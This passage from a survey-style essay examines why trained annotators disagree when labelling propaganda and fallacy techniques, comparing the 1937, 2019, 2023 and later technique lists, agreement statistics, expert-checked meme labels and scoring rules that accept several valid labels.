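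Dimitrov and colleagues' example of doubt has the same problem, because their list also includes smears. The example is a meme insinuating that the Oklahoma City bombing conveniently destroyed documents just before Hillary Clinton was to be indicted. The meme seems clearly to be a smear as well.

Name calling and loaded language differ more in grammar than in effect. Name calling uses "loaded labels" to characterise a subject, and loaded language is any wording with strong emotional implications, so nearly every insult fits both definitions. Under the guidelines, "rotten" in an advertisement's "rotten APPLE" is name calling, but "trash" in "They keep feeding these people with trash" is loaded language, although it labels what people are being fed just as "rotten" labels the product.

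Repetition has two definitions. The 2019 list defines it as repeating a message until the audience accepts it. The guidelines define it as repeating a word, phrase, story or image, but then tell annotators to mark every fragment that repeats the same message or information. Looking for repeated words and looking for repeated messages give different results on one of the guidelines' own examples, "Stupid people are so annoying. They prove their stupidity by saying stupid things." It repeats "stupid", but the second sentence makes a new claim. A writer who words one accusation three different ways repeats a message but no word. The guidelines add that repetition sometimes only keeps the topic in view, so annotators must judge that too.

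### One technique inside another, two at once, and two names

Some techniques are special cases of others. The guidelines call a straw man a type of red herring, and describe both appeal to hypocrisy and questioning the reputation as types of casting doubt. If one annotator marks a sentence as doubt and another marks it as questioning the reputation, they may just have chosen labels of different breadth, but a measure that accepts only identical labels counts this as disagreement. Grouping the techniques helps in that case because both labels belong to the "attack on reputation" group. It doesn't help with conversation killers, which the guidelines call a form of loaded language but place in a different group from loaded language.

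A passage that uses one technique can also contain a shorter passage that uses another, and each label is then correct for its own stretch of text. In the 2023 corpus, Piskorski and colleagues counted passages that lay wholly within a longer one and were at most two thirds of its length. Consequential oversimplifications often contained appeals to fear, since a slippery slope argument usually predicts a frightening outcome.

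Doubt and Questioning the Reputation also often occurred together, which the researchers took as a sign that they are hard to tell apart. They may also occur together because writers often use both against the same target, for example by calling a politician incompetent and then corrupt.

The same words can contain two techniques, neither of which is a type of the other, as with appeal to fear and false dilemma in the 2019 example about going to war or perishing. In the meme corpus, "the worst senate leader ever" is both name calling and exaggeration. Such exact overlap is rare. In the 2020 corpus, about 1.8% of annotations covered the same span as another with a different label. Partial overlap is more common, and merging the overlapping passages in that year's test articles reduced their number from 1,790 to 1,405. In *SemEval-2023 Task 3*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues report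 that the experienced annotators who settled the final version of the annotations decided case by case whether to keep overlapping labels or join them into one.

Finally, one technique can have two names. Bandwagon became "appeal to popularity" because annotators regularly misunderstood simple ideas with obscure names, such as "red herring". The guidelines give each technique a descriptive name and list the older names beside it. But annotators tended to rely on the descriptive names and ignore the definitions. Former fact-checkers marked passages as simplification because a fact was missing, although the definitions describe particular patterns of argument.

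Whataboutism and appeal to hypocrisy are nearly the same technique, yet the 2023 list includes both. Whataboutism was supposed to cover only changing the subject, but its definition keeps the 2019 wording, "charging them with hypocrisy without directly disproving their argument". The guidelines try to separate the two with examples. Pointing out that a president calls on others to resign but won't resign himself counts as an appeal to hypocrisy. Complaining that an unelected president can't cope with the crisis counts as whataboutism, although it doesn't accuse anyone of hypocrisy.

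Researchers who study fallacies divide the same techniques differently. Dimitrov and colleagues describe a corpus by Ivan Habernal and colleagues, who labelled about 1,300 arguments with five fallacies. One is ad hominem, an attack on the person, which corresponds to at least five techniques in the 2023 list. Another is "irrelevant authority". Judging by its name, it would cover citing Serena Williams on foreign policy but not Richard Dawkins on evolution, whereas "appeal to authority" covers both. A researcher could fairly safely relabel the 2023 attacks on persons as ad hominem, but not the reverse. Converting the authority labels in either direction would require rereading the texts.

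### Rules for hard cases

Under the guidelines, annotators judge a quotation from the speaker's point of view. In one of two example sentences, Putin says that Russia must attack because Ukrainian Nazis would otherwise invade, and the annotator marks an appeal to fear. In the other, the journalist writes that Putin is using fear to support the war, and the annotator marks an attack on reputation. The rule keeps annotators from overlooking propaganda in quotation marks, but it also means that a careful report with long extracts from a speech receives most of the speaker's labels. Anyone who compares newspapers by their number of techniques would need to remove the quotations first.

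The guidelines have no general rule for negation. One annotator might leave "The minister is no murderer" unmarked because the writer doesn't apply the label to him, and another might mark it as name calling because the denial still suggests the idea. Other rules settle some cases. The word "fear" alone doesn't make "There is no reason to fear this vaccine" an appeal to fear, and the definition of appeal to popularity includes claims that nobody disagrees.

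Annotators mark as little text as possible, and each technique also has its own rule for span boundaries. For loaded language, they extend the span only while each added word adds emotion, so they mark "Russian invasion" but not "of Ukraine". For a distraction, they mark only the fragment that introduces it, even if they need several sentences to recognise it. For doubt, they mark the questioning words and their target.

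The rule for appeals to fear is to mark the part that refers to the fear. But in their paper on the corpus, Piskorski and colleagues say that under the same instructions, annotators should include the claim that a justification supports. In "We must stop those refugees as they are terrorists", an annotator following the first rule would mark the last 19 characters, and one following the second would mark all 50. Under the 2019 formula for partial overlaps, their F1 would be 0.55, even though both followed instructions and chose the same label.

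Annotators choose a label by following a decision diagram, first to a group and then to a technique. If they are sure of the group but not the technique, they should use the group's name as the label. They use "Other" for passages that seem persuasive but fit nothing on the list, and they label irony according to its purpose, which is usually an attack on someone's reputation. Using the group name is a good way to record partial certainty, and it is easier for annotators than the 2019 flowchart, which always ended in a specific technique.

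### One passage and three lists

A leaflet could contain the passage "Doctors warn that children will die if this minister stays. Can we really trust a man like that?"

| Words | 1937 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctors warn that children will die if this minister stays" | Testimonial | Appeal to authority | Appeal to authority, if the tone relies on the doctors' standing |
| "children will die if this minister stays" | None, or card stacking if it is false | Appeal to fear | Appeal to fear, perhaps also consequential oversimplification |
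| "Can we really trust a man like that?" | None that fits well | Doubt | Casting doubt or questioning the reputation |

A reader with Miller's list would notice the doctors. He could then use the Lees' questions to ask who they are and what the accusation amounts to without them. He would have no name for the threat to the children, because Miller put fear under name calling and the passage doesn't call the minister any names, though "a man like that" hints at one.

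The 2019 list fits the passage best, with one label for each move. The passage's only evidence is the doctors' word, it presents the minister staying as the alternative to fear, and its question casts doubt on his credibility. Two of the labels overlap in the first sentence, so an annotator who stops after finding one will miss the other.

With the 2023 list, the annotator has more decisions to make. "Doctors warn" might be ordinary sourcing, and the annotator can tell only from the tone. The passage never says that the minister should go, but the guidelines allow the justified idea to be implicit. "If this minister stays" has the "if A, then B" form of a consequential oversimplification, but it has only one step, and the definition describes a chain. The rule on quoted speech adds another difficulty, because from the doctors' point of view the sentence is a warning and possibly an appeal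 to fear, while whoever wrote the leaflet is making the appeal to authority.

The second sentence is the hardest to label. "Trust" suggests credibility, which points to doubt, while "a man like that" suggests moral character, which points to questioning the reputation. The annotator should choose doubt if the children would die because the minister is incompetent, and questioning the reputation if they would die because he takes bribes from a drug company. The leaflet doesn't give the reason, so the most defensible label is the group name, attack on reputation. The 2025 list doesn't make either sentence easier to label, and it adds appeal to pity as another candidate for the dying children.

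## 2023-2026: why trained annotators disagree

Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, found that agreement was still low among annotators using the 2023 guidelines, which run to 60 pages and include a rule for where the span of each technique begins and ends. This suggests that the 2019 annotators did not disagree mainly because their instructions were too short.

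About 40 annotators marked some 37,000 spans in the 2023 corpus of news articles in six languages. All were native or near-native speakers of the language they annotated. Most were media analysts or researchers in linguistics, and about 80% had annotated news-like texts before. They read the guidelines, answered multiple-choice questions online, practised on sample articles and discussed the results with the organisers. At least two people then annotated each article independently. Every week the organisers sent each pair a report of possible conflicts between their annotations, and a curator later settled the final labels with them.

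Before curation, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.342, about half the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Stefanovitch and Piskorski point out that this figure reflects how much disagreement the curators had to resolve more than the quality of the final labels. When they split the annotators into a better and a weaker half, the alphas were 0.415 and 0.250. Two of the curators had annotated the same articles before they became curators, and their alpha was 0.588, still below the minimum.

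The "better" annotators here are those who agreed more with the curators. The curators first picked the better half by their own impression. Stefanovitch and Piskorski then scored each annotator against the final labels, and the average F1 score was 0.603 for the better half and 0.284 for the other. Since the curators had also shaped those labels, this check was likely to confirm their impression.

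### Disagreement about each technique

Stefanovitch and Piskorski also calculated how often annotators disagreed about each label. They used pairs of spans that two annotators had marked in almost the same place and that differed in length by at most 10%. For each technique, they calculated the share of pairs with that label from at least one annotator in which the other had chosen a different label. They again split the annotators in half, this time by their average kappa with the others. The table gives nine of the 23 techniques.

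| Technique | All annotators | Better half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0.426 | 0.286 | 0.456 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.222 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.158 |
| Questioning the reputation | 0.266 | 0.213 | 0.372 |
| Name calling | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.315 |
| Loaded language | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| False dilemma | 0.400 | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
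| Appeal to time | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.333 |

Agreement among all annotators can be lower than agreement within either half because it also includes pairs with one person from each half.

Stefanovitch and Piskorski class doubt as difficult, appeal to authority as easy and appeal to fear as very easy. The figures for authority are the least trustworthy. The weaker annotators' disagreement of 1.00 on authority means that they never agreed on the label, but nine of the 23 techniques have the same figure for this group, which suggests that very few pairs of spans qualified. A single disputed passage would be enough to produce a 1.00. Stefanovitch and Piskorski don't give the number of pairs, and even the 0.222 for all annotators could be two disagreements in nine pairs.

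The low figure for fear, 0.091, is also less informative than it seems, because it covers only cases where two annotators marked almost exactly the same words. If one annotator marks all 36 characters of the leaflet's "Can we really trust a man like that?" as doubt, and another marks only the last 29 as questioning the reputation, the pair doesn't count because the lengths differ by more than 10%. A passage that only one annotator marks doesn't count either, and in 2019 the annotators disagreed mainly in that way. The figure therefore means that when two people mark nearly identical passages and one calls them an appeal to fear, the other calls them something else about one time in eleven. It doesn't measure how often both notice an appeal to fear.

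### Why software does well on doubt

Stefanovitch and Piskorski also made a confusion matrix, which shows how often one annotator chose one label where another chose a different one. Annotators confused loaded language with more labels than they did any other technique, and most often with name calling. They also often confused doubt with questioning the reputation. Loaded language still has one of the lowest rates in the table, 0.042. The matrix counts confusions, so a very common label collects many of them even if annotators rarely get it wrong, and loaded language and name calling together make up nearly half of all the annotations.

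Annotators disagree about doubt more than about almost any other technique, yet software trained on the final labels identifies it better than most other techniques. Stefanovitch and Piskorski's explanation is that doubt is often part of another technique. Two annotators who each choose one label for the same attack on a minister may therefore choose different labels that both fit.

There are at least two other reasons. Doubt is one of the most common labels, so software has many examples to learn from. Piskorski and colleagues trained one system per language on the 2026 Slavic corpus and found that scores tended to rise with the number of examples. For doubt, F1 was 0.53 in Bulgarian with 316 training sentences, 0.22 in Polish with 221 and 0.15 in Russian with 66. Software is also trained and scored on labels that curators have already reconciled, whereas the annotators' disagreement is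 measured before that stage.

A system can therefore score well on the doubt label by reproducing one team's decisions. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained software on the 2019 corpus and compared its labels with those of three experts on 200 articles written by a language model. Agreement among the experts was substantial for appeal to fear and moderate for doubt, but the software agreed with them so little on doubt that Jose and colleagues dropped the label from the rest of the study. Different labelling habits are probably not the whole explanation, because the articles were also unlike those in the training corpus.

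### Causes that came up in the project's meetings

Stefanovitch and Piskorski collected several causes of disagreement from regular meetings with annotators and curators. Perceptions of loaded language and name calling differed between cultures. Some annotators applied their own views of what counts as an authority or a value, although the guidelines made those views irrelevant. An annotator who doesn't regard the Pope as an authority might leave the guidelines' example "Since the Pope said that this aspect of the doctrine is true" unmarked. Other annotators overlooked negation, so they didn't mark an appeal to popularity when a text claimed that nobody supports something.

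Many annotators had probably not read the guidelines thoroughly and relied on the techniques' names. Some media analysts drew on their own knowledge of the subject, mainly when marking simplifications and distractions, and some confused the task with fact-checking. Stefanovitch and Piskorski conclude that, for most techniques, disagreement came from professional habits and departures from the guidelines rather than from subjective perception.

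Stefanovitch and Piskorski may be right, but they didn't count how many disagreements had each cause, and they had helped to write the guidelines. Some of their own figures don't fit this explanation. People who understand the rules well should disagree less than people who don't, yet on 13 of the 23 techniques the better half of the annotators disagreed more than the weaker half or the annotators as a whole. The difference is tiny for some of these, such as fear, but large for repetition (0.667 against 0.400), which they attribute to the two different definitions in the guidelines. They mark all 13 as techniques whose definitions may need clarifying.

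### Memes checked by an expert

In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) had an expert in argumentation and persuasion techniques check the labels while annotators were still working, because two annotators who agree can both be wrong. The project applied the 22 techniques of the 2021 list to about 10,000 memes. The web page for the data, *Annotation of Persuasion Techniques on Memes*, identifies them as the memes of a 2024 competition.

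Two companies did the annotation. After reading the guidelines and watching a video tutorial, two annotators labelled the text of each meme, then the whole meme, and then discussed their labels with a consolidator. Each week the expert relabelled about 100 of the consolidated memes, wrote a report on the errors, and met the annotators and consolidators to discuss them. The expert checked 1,661 memes in total.

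Consolidation clearly helped. In the larger team, the average annotator's weekly kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, while that of the consolidated labels ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. But annotators' labels were not reliably closer to the expert's in weeks when the annotators agreed more with each other. The correlations were low and not statistically significant. Bassi and colleagues conclude that agreement between annotators is a poor guide to whether the labels are correct. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the larger team worked for only about 13 weeks. With 13 data points, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

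Bassi and colleagues sorted the remaining errors into three kinds:

| Kind of error | Definition | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The expert found a technique that the consolidated labels lacked | 1,102 | 55% |
| Wrong | The consolidated labels had a technique that the expert did not find | 706 | 35% |
| Substituted | Both marked nearly the same words (75% overlap) but named different techniques | 193 | 10% |

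These errors survived consolidation, so in most cases two annotators and a consolidator had all missed something the expert saw. This supports the conclusion Da San Martino and colleagues drew from annotators' gamma scores in 2019, that omission is a major source of disagreement.

The number of substitutions is small partly because of how they were counted. Bassi and colleagues counted substitutions only in the text of a meme, because labels for the whole meme have no spans to compare. If the annotators called an image a smear and the expert called it doubt, this counted as one wrong label and one missed label. Substitutions are therefore more common than 193 suggests, and the other two errors less common, though nobody can tell from the published totals by how much.

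### Feedback from the expert

Wrong labels clustered in certain weeks on a few techniques, such as thought-terminating cliché, loaded language and repetition, and fell quickly after the next meeting. Missed labels changed little with feedback. Annotators kept missing loaded language, name calling and smears throughout the project, and the smaller team showed the same pattern. Bassi and colleagues infer that wrong labels come from misunderstanding a definition, which an expert can correct, and that missed labels have other causes, such as mental overload, lapses of attention or different readings of a meme.

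Overall, the larger team made significantly fewer errors in the rest of the project than in its first week, when it had received no feedback. But Bassi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group working without an expert, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement. A week with unusually many errors would also tend to be followed by a better one, even without intervention.

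Since experts are expensive, Bassi and colleagues went on to calculate when they should step in. In their model, annotators who start with an error rate *p*, and for whom the expert finds *Z* errors, afterwards have the error rate

p / (1 + bZ)

where *b* is a measure of how much people learn from each error. Their worked example sets *b* at 0.00046 and has the expert check 362 labelling decisions. Annotators who get 80% of those decisions wrong would make about 290 errors, and one meeting with the expert would lower their error rate to about 71%. The model times each check by the annotators' current error rate, and it puts the cost of such a schedule at 4,716, against 5,469 for the regular checks. Bassi and colleagues warn against taking this comparison literally. The model also assumes that feedback corrects all errors equally, although their own results suggest that it corrects wrong labels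 much better than missed ones.

A greater weakness of the study is that it treated one expert's labels as correct. The research team reviewed a sample of them informally, but no second expert labelled the same memes independently. The two curators of 2023 had an alpha of only 0.588 with each other, near the top of the 0.46 to 0.61 range for agreement between the consolidated labels and the expert. The measures and materials differ, but a second expert might well have disagreed with the first about as often as the consolidated labels did. Some of the 2,001 "errors" would then be differences of opinion between competent people.

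### Weighing the explanations

Inattention is the best explanation for many of the missed labels. Loaded language and name calling are easy to understand, and the annotators had marked them many times, so they probably didn't need them explained. Weekly feedback made little difference, as one would expect if the annotators knew the techniques but overlooked instances of them. But an annotator can also notice a mildly emotional word and decide it isn't strong enough to mark. In the data, this looks the same as a lapse of attention, and Bassi and colleagues don't report asking annotators why they had left something out.

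In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025), three annotators read 355 English-language tweets that an earlier project had judged to be Russian propaganda, and chose the most important of 14 techniques for each. Their alpha was 0.123, and all three chose the same technique for only 7.6% of the tweets. Most of the tweets contained several propagandistic passages, so annotators had to decide which one mattered most.

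In a second round, a language model first marked the passages and suggested a label for each. Alpha rose to 0.594, all three annotators agreed on 47.9% of the tweets, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds. The higher agreement could mean that annotators disagree because they look at different passages, but they also saw the suggested labels and may have followed them. Showing annotators the passages without the labels would separate the two effects.

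Between the rounds, Sahitaj and colleagues also replaced the most experienced annotator with a newcomer. They chose the second set of tweets so that the techniques were more evenly represented, which tends to raise alpha even if annotators are no better at the task. The remaining annotators had also had practice.

Poor training also explains part of the disagreement. The better half of the 2023 annotators disagreed about false dilemma in 15% of the matched cases, compared with 40% for all annotators. Stefanovitch and Piskorski reasonably take such a gap to mean that the technique can be taught, and the quick drop in wrong labels on the meme project supports this. But the better half was chosen for its high agreement, so it was bound to agree more on average, whatever the reason. Poor training also can't account for most of the disagreement if the better half reached an alpha of only 0.415.

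Background knowledge seems to matter most for techniques that concern the logic or relevance of an argument. In 2023, annotators disagreed about red herrings and whataboutism in half of the matched cases. Piskorski and colleagues found the same kinds of technique hardest in the Slavic corpus. They explain that a change of subject can feel relevant in a long debate, so annotators have to remember the original question. Annotators also have to recall what the opponent said earlier to spot a straw man, and think of the causes the speaker left out to spot an oversimplified cause.

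Stefanovitch and Piskorski regard the use of outside knowledge as a professional bias. But an annotator who followed the rules strictly would often be unable to tell whether a speaker had left out a cause, so the disagreement comes as much from the definitions as from the annotators. Stefanovitch and Piskorski don't report a comparison of the media analysts with the linguists, which would show whether professional background makes a difference.

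There is good evidence that a few labels have faulty definitions, notably repetition and the pair of doubt and questioning the reputation. Even the better half of the annotators disagreed widely over flag-waving (0.667) and appeal to time (0.750), which suggests that those definitions are faulty as well, although these figures too may come from a handful of passages.

Better wording can't remove every overlap, because a text may do several things at once. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) replaces techniques with 17 labels for what a message is meant to achieve, such as shifting blame, distorting reality or delegitimising an opponent. To create the labels, five annotators with a background in computer science described the aim of 300 tweets in their own words, and the researchers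 grouped the descriptions. Annotators using the labels reached a kappa of 0.309. Stähelin and colleagues say that annotators often disagreed because several aims were plausible at the same time, rather than because the guidelines were unclear. One tweet, for example, received two votes for shifting blame, two for distorting reality and three for delegitimising. Researchers who take this view may keep all the votes instead of choosing one label.

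The evidence for cultural differences is weak, because people who annotate in different languages never label the same text. To get round this, Stefanovitch and Piskorski designed a measure that compares similar texts instead. Software turns each span into a list of numbers, so that spans with similar meanings have similar numbers even in different languages. Agreement is then

(number of similar pairs with the same label) / (number of similar pairs)

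Agreement on the curated articles in French, Italian, Polish and Russian was 0.619 within languages and 0.519 between them. Without loaded language and name calling, it fell to 0.469 and 0.298.

The gap between languages could come from culture, but the curators worked on one language at a time and may just have developed different habits. For example, two Italian annotators labelled words for "fascist" as loaded language, while a Polish annotator labelled two forms of the word as name calling. Both labels fit the word, so this is probably a difference in habit. The measure is also rough, since Stefanovitch and Piskorski examined 502 pairs it had flagged as inconsistent and found that the two texts had unrelated meanings in 237 of them.

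### Why the figures for newer corpora can't be ranked

Several projects published agreement figures in 2025 and 2026. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,266 Indian articles about a citizenship law and the farmers' protests. Nine annotators labelled whole articles, using the 18 techniques of 2019 plus two more, assertion (stating something as fact without support) and glittering generalities. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) added 3,922 labelled spans to the same articles. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 48,000 news passages and social media posts in Arabic and English, with the 23 techniques of the 2023 list. The table compares their figures with those of the tweet and meme projects.

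| Material | Whose labels were compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, one label each | Annotators with each other | Alpha | 0.123 |
| Tweets, with a language model's suggestions | Annotators with each other | Alpha | 0.594 |
| Tweets, labelled by aim | Annotators with each other | Kappa | 0.309 |
| Indian articles, labels for the whole article | Annotators with each other | Fleiss' kappa | 0.312 |
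| Same articles and labels | Annotators with each other | Jaccard similarity | 0.364 |
| Indian articles, spans | Annotators with each other | Overlap F1 | 0.63 |
| Arabic texts, spans | Annotators with the consolidated version | Gamma | 0.546 |
| English texts, spans | Annotators with the consolidated version | Gamma | 0.535 |
| Memes | Consolidated version with an expert | Kappa | 0.46 to 0.61 |

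The two figures for whole Indian articles measure agreement on the same annotation work. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels that two annotators both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator labels an article with fear, smears and doubt, and another labels it with fear and assertion, they share one label out of four, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.25. Unlike kappa, Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for chance or count techniques that both annotators left out as agreement.

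The highest figure in the table, 0.63 for the Indian spans, has the weakest basis. Afroz and colleagues calculated it from 20 articles containing 46 spans, just over two for each of the 20 techniques. They deliberately included ambiguous cases, which should have lowered the score. But they had also trained the annotators in repeated rounds until agreement was satisfactory, and F1 doesn't correct for chance, both of which should have raised it.

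Kmainasi and colleagues computed their gamma scores for Arabic and English by comparing each annotator with the consolidated version. On that comparison, the 2019 annotators scored between 0.42 and 0.76 for spans, and the new scores lie within that range. The new scores are much higher than the 0.30 to 0.34 also reported for 2019, but those earlier figures measure the annotators' agreement with each other. Jose and colleagues mix up the two comparisons when they describe the 2019 agreement as "rising" to 0.42-0.76 after consolidation, since those figures compare the annotators' original work with the final version they had helped to produce.

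Stähelin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.309 for their own labels, compared with 0.594 for the 14-technique list of Sahitaj and colleagues, and conclude that the older categories are easier to apply consistently. But 0.594 is also the alpha of the annotators who had seen a language model's suggestions. If it is the same measurement, the suggestions may explain the difference as much as the lists do. Without suggestions, annotators using those 14 techniques had reached only 0.123.

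Comparisons within one project are safer, because the people and the texts stay the same. The annotators of the Indian articles reached a kappa of 0.611 when judging whether an article favoured the government, the opposition or neither, compared with 0.312 for techniques. Broader categories helped the unaided annotators of the tweets only a little. When Sahitaj and colleagues sorted the 14 techniques into three groups, alpha rose from 0.123 to 0.207. All three annotators chose the same group for 27.9% of the tweets, but much of that agreement was due to chance.

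## 2022-2026: one correct label or several

The computational linguist Barbara Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for cases where annotators give different labels that are all plausible. Plank disputes the usual practice of treating the consolidated annotation as correct and annotators' departures from it as mistakes, and prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both hold. Nearly everyone agrees on whether a picture contains a bird, but people differ over whether a comment is toxic, and more than one answer may be reasonable. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), a study Plank cites, found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, which concerned whether one sentence follows from another. Plank urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels because a majority vote discards this variation.

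Plank's definition excludes errors such as slips of attention, but Plank admits that researchers have largely overlooked the problem of telling errors from real variation.

Bassi and colleagues, whose expert checked the labels on memes, put more weight on rules. They accept that labelling techniques leaves some room for interpretation, but argue that a dataset is valid only if annotators follow the basic rules. An annotator who marks "Dr Reyes, a toxicologist, says the town's water is safe to drink" as an appeal to fear has misapplied the definition, and the label is wrong even if someone calls it a different perspective.

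Under both views, many passages can have more than one label. For example, the single correct answer for "either we go to war or we will perish" consists of two labels. The views differ on passages where annotators can defend either of two labels, or can defend both labeling the passage and leaving it unmarked.

### Merging several readings

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two ways of handling such passages. In strong perspectivism, researchers keep all the annotators' labels and use them to train and test software. In weak perspectivism, they collect several readings and then reduce them to one label, by a vote or by discussion. This includes meetings of experts, if everyone can express a view before the group settles on one. By this definition, the consolidation stage of the 2019 corpus was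 already weak perspectivism. Bassi and colleagues describe their own procedure as weak perspectivism. They think strong perspectivism would also be valuable for technique labels, and they published the individual annotators' labels, though they didn't use them that way themselves.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on political images, defines weak and strong perspectivism by what researchers believe. Weak perspectivists think that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it, while strong perspectivists think that several valid answers coexist. These beliefs don't always determine how people handle labels. Someone who runs a news monitoring service may believe that a passage has two good labels and still merge them because the software needs one.

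Merging annotations into one label works with standard software, and discussion lets annotators correct their slips, as it did on the meme project. But a merged label doesn't show whether everyone agreed at once or one person gave in. Basile and colleagues worry about people who hold a minority view or feel intimidated in group discussions. The gold labels of the 2019 corpus also don't show which rejected marks were mistakes and which were defensible readings.

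### Accepting any of several labels

Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, built a test set that can record more than one acceptable answer. It has 200 English texts from Reddit discussions, online quizzes, articles about climate change and American political debates. The list has 23 fallacies, including appeals to fear and to authority but not doubt. Five of the researchers labelled the texts themselves, which took about 130 person-hours. They discussed each fallacious passage and either agreed on one label or recorded several as equally acceptable. Their format allows for three situations:

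- **Both labels are required**, as with the sentence about going to war or perishing.
- **Either label will do.** One example argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. This could be false causality, if the first win has nothing to do with the second, or causal oversimplification, if it helps him but other factors matter too.
- **The label is optional**, because leaving the passage unmarked is also acceptable.

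The test set has 203 fallacious passages and 268 labels, counting alternatives. About 28% of the passages have more than one acceptable label, and for 14 of them "no fallacy" is one of those labels.

Helwe and colleagues allow alternative labels, but they had to fill in a template from the text for each one. A label is wrong if nobody can fill in its template. The template for an appeal to fear is "If not P1, something terrible P2 will happen. Therefore, P1." The leaflet about the minister fits if P1 is that the minister goes and P2 is that children die.

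One of Helwe and colleagues' examples of a legitimate difference is less convincing. One reader may take "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" as a sensible warning, while another, who knows that the virus doesn't spread through contaminated surfaces, may take it as an appeal to fear. The second reader is better informed, so it is odd to treat the two readings as equally good. The annotators were allowed to look things up, so they could have checked how the virus spreads. An optional label makes more sense under the 2023 guidelines, which forbid outside knowledge.

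### Keeping both annotators' labels

*Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) took the strong approach. Its dataset, FAINA, has 1,440 Italian tweets from 2019 to 2022 about migration, climate change and public health. Two experts with backgrounds in linguistics and language technology labelled passages using a set of 20 fallacies, including doubt, appeal to authority (which here also covers popularity) and appeal to emotion (which covers fear).

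The annotators worked in five rounds, starting with 60 tweets and ending with 720. In each round they labelled the tweets separately, discussed every difference, corrected what both considered errors and kept the other differences. They updated the guidelines after each round. The work took about 380 person-hours and produced 5,279 labels from one annotator and 5,785 from the other.

Discussion raised agreement in every round, but by less each time, because the labels the annotators chose on their own were becoming more alike. Agreement after discussion hardly improved, with gamma for the spans staying between about 0.6 and 0.7 and a companion measure that focuses on the labels staying between 0.5 and 0.6. The annotators also became harder to persuade in later rounds, which Ramponi and colleagues attribute to a better understanding of the fallacies.

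On the label measure, doubt had the highest agreement of the 20 fallacies in the final dataset, at 0.71, compared with 0.61 for appeal to authority and 0.47 for appeal to emotion. In the 2023 project, doubt was one of the labels annotators disagreed about most. The difference may be due to the Italian guidelines, which list typical signs of doubt, such as rhetorical questions and words like "maybe", and put personal attacks under a separate label, ad hominem. But the Italian figures come from two annotators who had already discussed their disagreements, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones.

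The two annotators also decided which of their differences were errors. If one gave way, the difference was removed as an error, and if neither did, it stayed in the data as variation. A stubborn annotator would therefore leave more variation in the data than an accommodating one, even if both read the tweets the same way.

### Scoring a system against several answers

Both teams adapted the 2019 formula for partial overlaps. Helwe and colleagues count a predicted label as correct if it matches any of the acceptable ones, and they don't lower a system's recall when it leaves an optional passage unmarked. Ramponi and colleagues score a system against each annotator's labels separately and average the results.

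The leaflet about the minister shows the difference. Suppose two annotators mark its first sentence as an appeal to fear. For the second, "Can we really trust a man like that?", one chooses doubt and the other chooses questioning the reputation. The table gives the F1 scores of three systems that all mark the first sentence correctly and differ only on the second.

| Scoring rule | Marks reputation | Marks nothing | Marks doubt and reputation |
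|---|---|---|---|
| One gold label, doubt | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Either label accepted | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Each annotator separately, then averaged | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

With one gold label, a system that gives a different but defensible label scores lower than one that leaves the sentence unlabelled. Accepting either of the annotators' labels reverses that order, and so does averaging. If either label is accepted, though, a system can get full marks by listing every label that might fit. Averaging gives less credit for that, but a system that offers only one label can't get full marks when the annotators differ.

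To test their approach, Helwe and colleagues had four volunteers label 20 of the texts. The volunteers' average F1 was 0.186 against the researchers' labels. When each volunteer's labels in turn served as the standard, the other three averaged only 0.093 to 0.144. Helwe and colleagues conclude that their own labels make a better standard. Some of the difference probably arises because a standard that accepts several answers is easier to match.

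The score of 0.186 is still very low. Most of the gap is more likely due to the volunteers' difficulty with the task, since accepting the alternatives should have raised the score much further if the main cause were that several labels were right. Some volunteers took up to four hours to label the 20 texts, and the four volunteers each gave a different label to one sentence about gun regulation that the researchers did not consider a fallacy. They did much better at telling fallacious passages from sound ones, with an F1 of 0.749.

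In the Italian study, the best system's score for finding and naming fallacies was similar for both annotators, at 32.1 out of 100 against one's labels and 34.4 against the other's. Ramponi and colleagues also tried giving half credit when a system chose the broader category directly above the right label, which raised the average of the two scores from 33.3 to 37.0.

The choice of annotator mattered more when systems only had to list the fallacies in a tweet. The language model Llama 3, working from written definitions alone, scored 22.5 against each annotator. UmBERTo, an Italian model trained on the labelled tweets, scored 16.9 against the first annotator and 25.7 against the second. Llama 3 therefore ranked above UmBERTo on the first annotator's labels but below it on the second's.

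### Annotators' politics and nationality

If the interpretation of a text depends on the reader, people with different beliefs should differ in predictable ways. The closest evidence on propaganda labels comes from Da San Martino and colleagues' early trials with members of the public. It suggests such differences, but it concerns whole articles rather than individual techniques.

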